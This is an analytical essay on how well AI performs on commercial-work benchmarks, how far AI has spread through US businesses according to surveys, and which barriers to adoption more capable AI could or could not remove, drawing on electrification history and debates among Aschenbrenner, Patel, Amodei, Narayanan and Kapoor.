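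GDPval probably gives a higher score than the Remote Labor Index because it asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models can produce without operating complicated software. Both tests also leave out much of a real job, where an employee often has to find out what the client wants before there is a task to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

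The benchmark GDPx allows a more direct comparison because it tests AI research alongside finance and law. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in early November 2026, when the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that GPT-6 Astra was clearly the best model at the tasks on recursive self-improvement, while nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the best overall score to 19.3%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

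This looks like the narrow pattern, but the zeros depend heavily on the design of SemiAnalysis's test, which set extremely difficult finance and law tasks and gave no credit for partly correct work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. AI's scores in the same profession can therefore vary widely with the choice of tasks.

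Strict grading can also hide progress and then make it look sudden. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents in which an answer has to meet every requirement. If each task has ten separate requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it completes only 35% of the tasks. If it meets each one 99% of the time, it completes 90% of them. AI could therefore go from failing most commercial tasks to completing most of them without any major discovery.

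*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against purely narrow progress. It uses more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 job tasks. AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it leaves out much of the work where narrow progress would be easiest to see.

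These tests are too new to show whether progress in commercial work has accelerated. The Remote Labor Index came out in the same month that METR gives for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, so there is no earlier trend to compare. A doubled pace of research could have caused the sixfold rise in paid work, or the rise could have happened anyway.

High scores on general benchmarks do not yet guarantee work that an employer would accept. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

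## How far has AI spread through business, and what holds it back?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, and about half of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year. Most of them use it lightly, and most firms see no effect on their profits. AI is easy to get because anyone can buy a subscription. The harder problems are catching its errors, reorganising a firm around it, and working within limits set by law, staff and money.

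In the latest Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of businesses said they used AI, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, found in August 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day.

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026*, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

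### Why the surveys disagree

Survey estimates of AI use in business range from a fifth to nine-tenths, partly because surveys count different things. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

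*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI the most. Surveys at the end of 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI.

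Allen thinks these differences in counting are probably the main reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, uses the same Census survey and finds that weighting firms by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%. Most of the gap to 78% must therefore have another cause.

The wording of the questions is a likely reason the surveys differ. The 78% comes from a survey that gave executives a list of technologies to choose from, including image processing and robotics (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026), while the Census Bureau asks one general question. A manager who would not think of creating a marketing image as "using AI" may still tick a box for visual content. Allen adds that senior executives may now feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

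Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The old question missed firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts. Early papers took the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, but the St. Louis Fed's economists now consider that slow spread mostly an illusion.

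The share of US businesses using AI rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 25% a year later. Both figures come from the new question, so they are comparable. If the share kept rising by seven percentage points a year, half of US businesses would use AI by the middle of 2030.

Adoption could still speed up. TechInformed reports on a government working paper that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were about right, and according to Lichtenberg, adoption is now 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months ago. That is a small sign of acceleration, but growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, which make up most of all businesses.

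### Many users, few hours

Counting users overstates AI's importance to firms. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. Based on the same survey, AI saved an estimated 2.2% of working hours, or about 53 minutes per 40-hour week when averaged over all workers.

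A small share of workers accounts for most of the time saved with AI. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These are self-reported estimates, which can be badly wrong, as METR's trial with software developers showed. Still, a large difference between heavy and light users is probably real, because Gallup also finds that daily use varies widely by industry. It is 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in most others.

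Use within firms is similarly narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number.

In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said their companies were expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Programming is therefore ahead of other uses of AI in ordinary firms, as it is in AI companies.

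### Why most firms see no effect

The broadest evidence on AI's effects on firms comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but more than 90% of executives said it had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

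The economists counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. The true gain could be somewhat larger, because few executives would notice if AI raised sales per employee by half a percent in a year when prices and demand also changed. Many firms had also only just begun using AI. In the UK, the share using it rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. The survey ended before the models of 2026 came out, so it provides little evidence of what they can do.

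Even so, 0.29% is far below the 2.2% of working hours that US workers were saving by May 2026. Workers may exaggerate their savings, and the two surveys cover different periods, which could explain part of the difference. But a firm also has to turn saved time into higher sales or lower costs. A firm with 100 employees that saves 2.2% of their time gains the equivalent of about two jobs. If each person saves under an hour a week, though, the firm cannot cut two jobs. Its sales rise only if people use the time to serve more customers, and some will instead use it to write a better report or go home on time.

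This would explain why 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, while only 37% saw any effect on profit. Gallup found a similar contrast in May 2026. Among employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

About 6% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and said it had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how some of their work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This is weak evidence that redesign produces the profits, because the group had only 92 respondents and they judged their own results. Well-run firms may also be better at both redesigning work and making money. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, found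 few signs that firms using AI were pulling ahead in productivity.

Executives expect AI to have a larger but still modest effect over the next three years. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they predict on average that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, though 60% of them expect no effect on productivity. If AI removes the barriers to adoption within years, these forecasts will be far too low.

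The executives in this survey have been good at forecasting their own firms' sales a year ahead, but they have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve. Their forecasts are best read as a guide to what firms could do with AI much like today's. Even read this way, such forecasts can be too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

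### What firms say is in the way

Most businesses that don't use AI say it isn't applicable to their operations. In North Carolina, about 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months gave this reason, the Independent Tribune reports. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next. Among US firms with fewer than five employees, almost 82% called AI "not applicable", according to JBizNews.

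Some firms that answer "not applicable" are surely right. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that US adoption is lowest in industries that depend on physical work, such as farming, transport and construction. A chatbot cannot repair a roof, but it may help a roofing firm write quotes, answer customers, chase unpaid bills and do marketing, which is what firms most often use AI for. A firm may therefore answer "not applicable" because AI would not help, or because the owner does not know how it could.

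Firms that have tried AI give different reasons. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from an MIT project, blamed failed pilots mainly on tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to the way a firm worked. Its famous claim that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI deserves little weight, because it came from a few dozen interviews, a small survey and a review of public announcements. Its explanation for the failed pilots is more believable, because it matches what researchers say about models that cannot learn on the job.

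A shortage of skills holds back euro area firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan concludes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change", though McKinsey has an interest in saying so because it sells advice on organisational change.

The barriers to adoption fall into three broad kinds: shortcomings of the AI, the work of fitting it into the firm, and limits on permission, trust and resources. No survey cited here ranks all the barriers against each other. The distinction between kinds matters for whether recursive self-improvement could remove the barriers within years, because a better model directly fixes only the first kind.

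Some barriers to adoption are shortcomings of the AI itself, including errors, missing knowledge of the firm, and weak security. In November 2022, while booking a flight after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's rules didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay about C$800.

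The chatbot was older than ChatGPT, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind. But even rare mistakes can be expensive when nobody checks the answers. If an airline's AI answered a million questions a year and got one in a thousand wrong, it would give customers 1,000 wrong answers a year. Having staff check every answer would use up much of the time the AI saved.

An AI also lacks knowledge that nobody in the firm has written down, such as which customers always pay late. Security is a separate worry, because an AI agent that can read a firm's email and make payments could do a lot of damage if an attacker tricked it.

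To fit AI into their work, firms may have to clean up their data, replace old software, redesign jobs and train people. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a system that used IBM's Watson and was meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. During the project, the hospital moved to new patient-record software. A University of Texas System audit in 2016 found that nobody had connected the AI to the new software, and that doctors were not using the AI to treat patients.

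The auditors gave no opinion on the quality of the AI's medical advice. Problems with contracts and spending, as well as the records software, contributed to the project's failure. Still, even perfect advice would have been of little use to a doctor if the system could not read the patient's current records.

Many firms have the same problem on a smaller scale. An insurer might keep policies in one program, claims in another and customers' letters in scanned files. Before an AI can handle a claim, somebody has to give it access to all three and decide what it may change. Employees in Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* report larger gains where AI fits well with the systems they already use and where managers actively support it. Yet in August only 26% of US employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

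**Permission, trust and resources.** Even when an AI works and a firm's systems are ready for it, the firm may be unable to use it. The law may require a human decision, a customer's contract may forbid sharing data, or staff may refuse. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won an agreement that studios could not require writers to use AI, or use AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit, however well the models could write.

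Cost can also be a barrier, though mostly for firms that already use AI a lot. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price per token has fallen, but firms use so many more tokens that their bills have risen. The most successful users were about three times as likely as others to say costs limited their use of coding agents. Cost could therefore become a bigger obstacle as firms overcome other barriers and hand more work to agents.

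The changes firms make around AI are also hard to finance. Cyprus Mail reports that AI spending often goes on things that are difficult to use as collateral, such as software and new ways of organising work. If a firm stops repaying a loan for a delivery van, the bank can sell the van, but it has nothing to sell if the loan was for retraining a claims department. Firms may therefore have to use their own cash or pay more to borrow, which puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

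These barriers often occur together. An error by Air Canada's chatbot mattered because the airline was liable for it. Better AI might reduce both the errors and the liability, but a union agreement could stay in place however good the AI became.

### Factories took forty years to use electricity well

General-purpose technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, because firms first had to change how they worked. In the best-known account, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

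A steam-powered factory had one long shaft along the ceiling, and belts that carried power down to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to be near the engine. Owners often built taller factories to keep the shafts shorter. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then use lighter, single-floor buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had good reason to wait, because their old buildings still worked and a new factory was expensive. Productivity in US manufacturing finally surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration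 to electrification.

Much current use of AI adds it to existing work without reorganizing that work, much as factories once attached a large electric motor to their old shafts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mainly of subscriptions. An office saves some time when its staff use a chatbot to write the same letters as before. It would save more if the AI could read the case files, decide routine cases and pass only the difficult ones to staff, but that would require different jobs, software and rules.

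Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a firm that makes such changes can seem less productive at first. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 100,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off claims for a year to reorganise its records and train colleagues. The other 90 handle 90,000 claims, so measured productivity falls from 1,000 to 900 claims per employee. The reorganised records and the training are valuable, but ordinary statistics do not count them as output.

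The next year all 100 employees are back and handle 120,000 claims. Productivity now looks better than it is, because the statistics also leave out the earlier investment that made the gain possible. Measured productivity dips and then rises over time, like a J. The three economists estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16% higher if official statistics had counted the hidden investments that went with computers and software.

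The J-curve can explain the weak results so far only if firms are making the hidden investments, and most do not seem to be making many. Baslandze and colleagues also find a lag between AI use and productivity, but say that the typical firm has added little capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology. In McKinsey's survey, only a quarter of respondents outside the most successful group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned any work. Both surveys will have missed some reorganisation, since it consists of staff time and meetings. But the likelier explanation for many firms' weak results is that they have not yet entered the J-curve's initial dip.

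If so, both the gains and the costs of reorganisation are still to come. A sudden improvement in AI would reach firms that have barely started reorganising, so it would probably spread more slowly than the projection assumes, unless AI can do much of the reorganising itself.

Electricity's forty-year timeline is a poor forecast for AI. Factory owners had to wait for buildings to wear out, while an office can change its software and procedures within months. A firm can also rent computing power instead of building its own data centre. The history of electricity is still evidence that buying a technology and reorganising around it are separate steps, and that the second can take much longer.

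### AI reached people faster than it changed firms

New technologies spread faster than electricity did. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was much shorter for recent technologies.

This lag has nearly disappeared for AI, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Google's AI tools alone have more than a billion users a month. JPMorganChase studied payments by small businesses and concluded that AI, helped by falling costs, was spreading among them faster than electricity, personal computers or the internet had.

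But a technology can arrive quickly and still take a long time to become widely used. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delay before a technology reached poor countries had moved closer to the delay in rich ones, while the gap in how intensively the two groups used it had widened. AI may be following a similar pattern inside firms. Nearly half of US workers have used it in their jobs, yet it takes up about one working hour in sixteen.

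Individuals can adopt AI faster than businesses because they face fewer barriers. Someone who wants help with a letter can check the result alone and needs no approval or new software. The same person at work may have to use an approved tool, keep customers' data out of it and answer for any mistakes. Some employees have avoided these restrictions by using AI without telling their employers, though Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms.

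Revenue has grown faster than the number of firms using AI. In early 2026 Google's cloud business was growing by 63% and Amazon's by 28%, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of business adoption because it includes ordinary computing and large sales to AI companies. The five largest builders of data centres planned to invest more than $650 billion over the year, but that reflects the sales they expect rather than firms' current use of AI.

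AI revenue can grow quickly while adoption spreads slowly if a small number of customers use far more AI than before. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the current investment. If software firms tripled their use of coding agents, AI revenue could rise sharply with no increase in the number of businesses using AI in the Census figures.

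## Which barriers to adoption could more capable AI remove?

More capable AI could remove most of the barriers caused by AI's own shortcomings, such as errors, and do much of the technical work of integrating AI into a firm. It would do less to remove barriers posed by regulators, contracts, courts and reluctant staff, and would make a few barriers worse. In many firms, the speed of adoption would then depend mostly on how long people take to approve AI, negotiate over it and get used to it.

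### The drop-in remote worker

Much of the optimism about adoption goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who knows nothing about the company and isn't much use yet but will be quite useful in a month. He expected AI companies to get models past this stage by 2027. Models would learn about a firm from its documents and messages, work on one problem for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as a person does.

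He called the result a "drop-in remote worker". It would join video calls, message colleagues, use the firm's existing software and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Firms already know how to take on remote employees, so they would need to build few special connections to their systems and redesign little of their work.

Aschenbrenner argued that weaker models take so much effort to build into a firm's work that the drop-in worker might arrive before firms have finished. The economic value of AI would then jump, an effect he compared to a sonic boom. If he is right, today's slow adoption is weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt much better AI. A firm that has barely reorganised would also have lost little by waiting, since the later AI would fit into its existing organisation.

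The drop-in AI worker does not exist yet. Models still learn little on the job, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only one freelance project in six, too few for a human remote worker to keep the job.

Aschenbrenner also conceded that social choices or regulation could easily slow the spread of AI in professions such as medicine and law. His larger argument did not depend on adoption in those professions, because he thought automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Such delays matter more for predicting when hospitals and law firms will use AI.

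### Is slow adoption a sign of missing ability?

Dwarkesh Patel made the argument more bluntly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He called talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that cannot do the work. Firms hire people all the time, he argued, even though employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a mistake is expensive. An AI with human abilities should be easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already done the job well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put the revenue of AI companies at about a ten-thousandth of that. He concluded that the models were far less capable than the workers.

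If Patel is right, most barriers to adoption are gaps in ability that better AI will remove. But his comparison with hiring overlooks that firms find it easy to employ people partly because laws, insurers and managers have had generations to adapt to human employees. Hospitals have procedures for checking a doctor's licence, and courts have rules for dealing with a doctor's negligence, but few such arrangements exist for AI.

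Copies of an AI also share its faults. If one of a hundred human claims handlers misreads a policy, the other ninety-nine may still get it right, but a hundred copies of one AI will probably all make the same mistake. A careful firm would therefore test an AI for longer than it would test a recruit, though it would have to do so only once for all the copies.

Patel put his view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei disagreed, even though he guessed that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only one to three years away. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

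His evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can set it up very easily, yet start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. In a large company, the lawyers have to agree, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and executives have to explain why it is worth, say, $50 million. Someone then has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Some customers wanted the product so much that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

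This is good evidence against the simplest form of Patel's argument. The same product reached some firms later than others, so missing abilities cannot explain the whole delay, although the delay lasted only months.

Amodei was less sure how long very powerful AI would take to bring in trillions of dollars. He suggested one or two years, possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, but his uncertainty also affects what Anthropic spends. He would not buy enough computing power to serve tenfold annual growth, because the company could go bankrupt if that growth came even a year late.

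### Fewer errors, less checking

Supervision is the barrier that better AI would reduce most directly. Suppose an AI makes a costly mistake with probability p, each mistake costs L, and a check that would catch it costs c. The firm saves money by dropping the check when

p × L < c.

If checking a case costs $5 and a mistake costs $500, a firm can stop checking once the AI gets fewer than one case in 100 wrong. If a mistake costs $50,000, the AI has to get fewer than one in 10,000 wrong. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% would therefore end routine checking where a mistake costs $500, but not where it costs $50,000.

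The firm also has to know how often its AI makes mistakes. If it checks n typical cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without an error. A firm with 1,000 cases a month would need two and a half years to check that many, however good the AI was.

A firm could shorten the wait by testing the AI on old cases or relying on other firms' experience, but such tests can mislead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool was meant to give early warning, but one of the clues in its training data was whether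 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they are treating sepsis.

A more capable AI might have noticed this flaw, so better AI can improve testing as well as the work itself. But it could not shorten the wait for 30,000 new cases.

### AI that installs itself

Amodei describes small jobs that slow down a company's use of AI, such as changing security permissions or rewriting an old program that checks code before release. The model can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to. A more capable model could find such jobs itself. It could work out how a firm's databases fit together, write the missing connections, transfer old records and prepare training for staff. No earlier technology could do this. When factories adopted electric motors, for example, people had to redesign the factories.

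Some obstacles are people who benefit from the way things are. The essayist Gwern gives the examples of an employee whose career depends on nobody reading certain data and a department that defends its territory. The employee will obstruct an AI that asks for the data just as much as a human analyst. The chief executive could overrule the employee or the department, but first has to find out what is happening and decide it is worth a fight.

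The quality of management seems to matter too. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) reports that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may have more money to experiment. If management is the cause, AI could help by giving bad managers good advice, provided they follow it.

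### New firms instead of old ones

AI could also spread without reluctant firms adopting it, if new firms took their customers. A new firm has no old software to replace, no staff to retrain and no established departments to resist the change. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, Patel argued that people overlook the collective advantages of AI workers, which a company could copy, merge and scale up. If one AI became unusually good at settling claims, for instance, a new insurer could run a thousand copies of it the next day, and older insurers would have to change or lose customers.

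But a new firm has to win customers' trust and raise money, and in some industries the rules are harder on newcomers than on established firms. Most American states, for example, restrict who may share in legal fees, so lawyers have to own and finance the firms that serve clients (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*). A software company therefore cannot simply open a cheap law firm.

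LegalZoom automates routine legal work such as preparing trademark filings. Customers in Missouri sued in 2011, claiming that it was practising law without a licence, and LegalZoom agreed to compensate them and change its business model. Similar disputes followed in North Carolina, California and New Jersey, the latest in 2024. Better software would not have helped, because the complaint was that the company had no licence to do the work.

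Newcomers can sometimes avoid an obstacle by working differently. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter essay sceptical of a sudden takeoff, gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s. They avoided the expensive research of Western companies by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs. They still needed years of trial, dealings with regulators and institutional change to reshape the industry. New firms could well spread AI faster than old ones, but it would still take time.

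### The case that AI will spread like other technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's largest economic effects will take decades, because product development, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limits. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and how fast organisations find new business models, and that these have little to do with how fast the technology improves.

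The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that many of the limits on adoption lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design, however fast AI research becomes. For the same reason, it says, a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to its view, or an impressive one less so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In most cases, the organisations still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models were available, but their failures were harder to anticipate.

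A legal case from New York shows how little ability can matter when the law restricts who may give advice. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the cases have no merit. New York lets them respond by ticking boxes on a form, but the form asks, for example, whether they wish to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's long delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, and went to court to establish that they could lawfully do so. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court threw out the order that protected it.

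The main barrier to offering legal help through AI is legal risk, which would remain even if AI became a hundred times better. Chatbots could explain a legal term such as "laches" years ago. But according to Curl and colleagues, the legal status of AI tools that give such help is still unclear, and their providers risk fines or even criminal charges.

AI could also make courts a bottleneck. Curl and colleagues expect that if lawyers produce far more documents, judges will take longer to decide cases or leave more of the work to assistants. This would not stop law firms from buying AI, because each side in a lawsuit would have a strong reason to buy it before the other. But their clients might wait just as long for a result.

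### How well the two sides answer each other

Amodei responds to the regulatory argument by saying that regulators in rich countries usually find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and has a lot of money in it. His example is the sale of American AI chips to China, which continues even though he thinks the case against it is overwhelming.

This is more convincing for office software than for medicine. Amodei himself worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle them, and he wants regulators to reform that system. He also points out that getting vaccines to everyone took about a year and a half, even in the COVID-19 emergency.

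Regulators could use AI too, and Technologik describes this as one of the best ways to prepare institutions for faster change. An AI could read a 10,000-page application in minutes and point out what is missing. This would help when the delay comes from reading applications, but not when the regulator is waiting to see whether patients become ill.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when they extend it from high-stakes decisions to the whole economy, because most office work does not need a regulator's approval. AI could also break the historical pattern they describe, since the technologies in their examples could not help to install themselves. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite enormous costs. This example shows that an obstacle can survive for decades after a better technology appears. But nobody can start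 a competing air traffic control system, whereas a new accounting firm can take clients from an old one.

They also admit in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with an argument that is supposed to hold however fast AI improves. If the barriers had nothing to do with AI's abilities, self-improvement would not affect them.

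### A deployment that takes 24 months

A hypothetical example illustrates how much adoption time depends on the barriers that remain. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to start using AI to process claims, completing one step at a time. Technical work, such as connecting databases and testing, takes 10 months, and approval, contracts and retraining take 14. A new insurer can skip seven of those 14 months because it has no old contracts to renegotiate and hires people who already know how to work with AI.

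| Speed of technical work | Established insurer | New insurer |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 months | 17 months |
| Ten times faster | 15 months | 8 months |
| Instant | 14 months | 7 months |

Once the technical work is ten times faster, further progress in AI saves the established insurer only one more month, while skipping half of the other steps saves seven months. The new insurer needs about 70% as long as the established one at today's speed, but only half as long with very fast AI.

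The example is too pessimistic if AI can also shorten the other steps. Suppose the 14 months consist of six for approval, three for contracts and five for retraining. AI might draft the contracts, leaving people two rounds of negotiation that take one month in total. If it works like an ordinary colleague, staff may need only two months to get used to it. The established insurer would then finish in ten months and spend more than half of that time waiting for approval.

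Even 14 months would fit easily into a projection about the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will take decades because they expect firms and AI developers to go through many rounds of using a product, learning what is wrong with it and building a better one. If transforming the insurer takes five rounds, it would take ten years at today's speed and a little over six with technical work ten times faster. The new insurer would need only three years and four months.

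The number of rounds may therefore matter as much as the length of each one. A true drop-in worker would need very few rounds because it could correct itself from day to day, as a person does, while an AI that needs a new product version to fix each serious mistake would need many.

### Software engineers are still here

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is further ahead there than in most other work and few laws stand in the way. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but complains that people took it to mean that 90% of software engineers would lose their jobs. He describes several stages in between:

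1. AI writes 90% of the code, and later all of it.
2. AI does 90% of an engineer's present tasks, including testing and writing memos, and later all of them.
3. Firms need 90% fewer engineers.

Amodei expects the last stage to come eventually, but says engineers could find higher-level work even after AI does everything they do today. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, says he was earlier too optimistic about AI coding, or at least about how quickly it would spread.

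In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that works for its users. AI has compressed the writing, but they argue that the other two parts resist automation and that better AI alone will not overcome this. Because they see this resistance even in an industry with so little regulation, they expect most other professions to be even safer from replacement by AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the data does not support the claim that AI is causing mass unemployment.

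Deciding what AI agents should do can take a surprising amount of human work. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) noticed that, by Google's own account, the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how much human work went into it.

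Engineers have also moved between these layers before. In 1995, the United States had about 500,000 computer programmers, who mainly write code. By 2025, it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose work is much broader, according to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*. Together, the two occupations grew fivefold.

But the fact that engineers still have jobs is weak evidence that AI can never do the outer layers. Engineers would still have jobs if those layers always need people, but also if models are just not good enough at them yet. METR's tests suggest that models are still poor at some tasks that require judgement, so their ability is still a limit. Somebody will always have to say what they want from a piece of software, but that might take one person where there are now twenty engineers.

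On adoption, the experience of software firms mostly supports the optimists. Firms gave AI to their engineers and did not have to replace them to use it. Use spread quickly once the tools were good enough. Amodei's large customers also adopted it, though they took months longer than start-ups.

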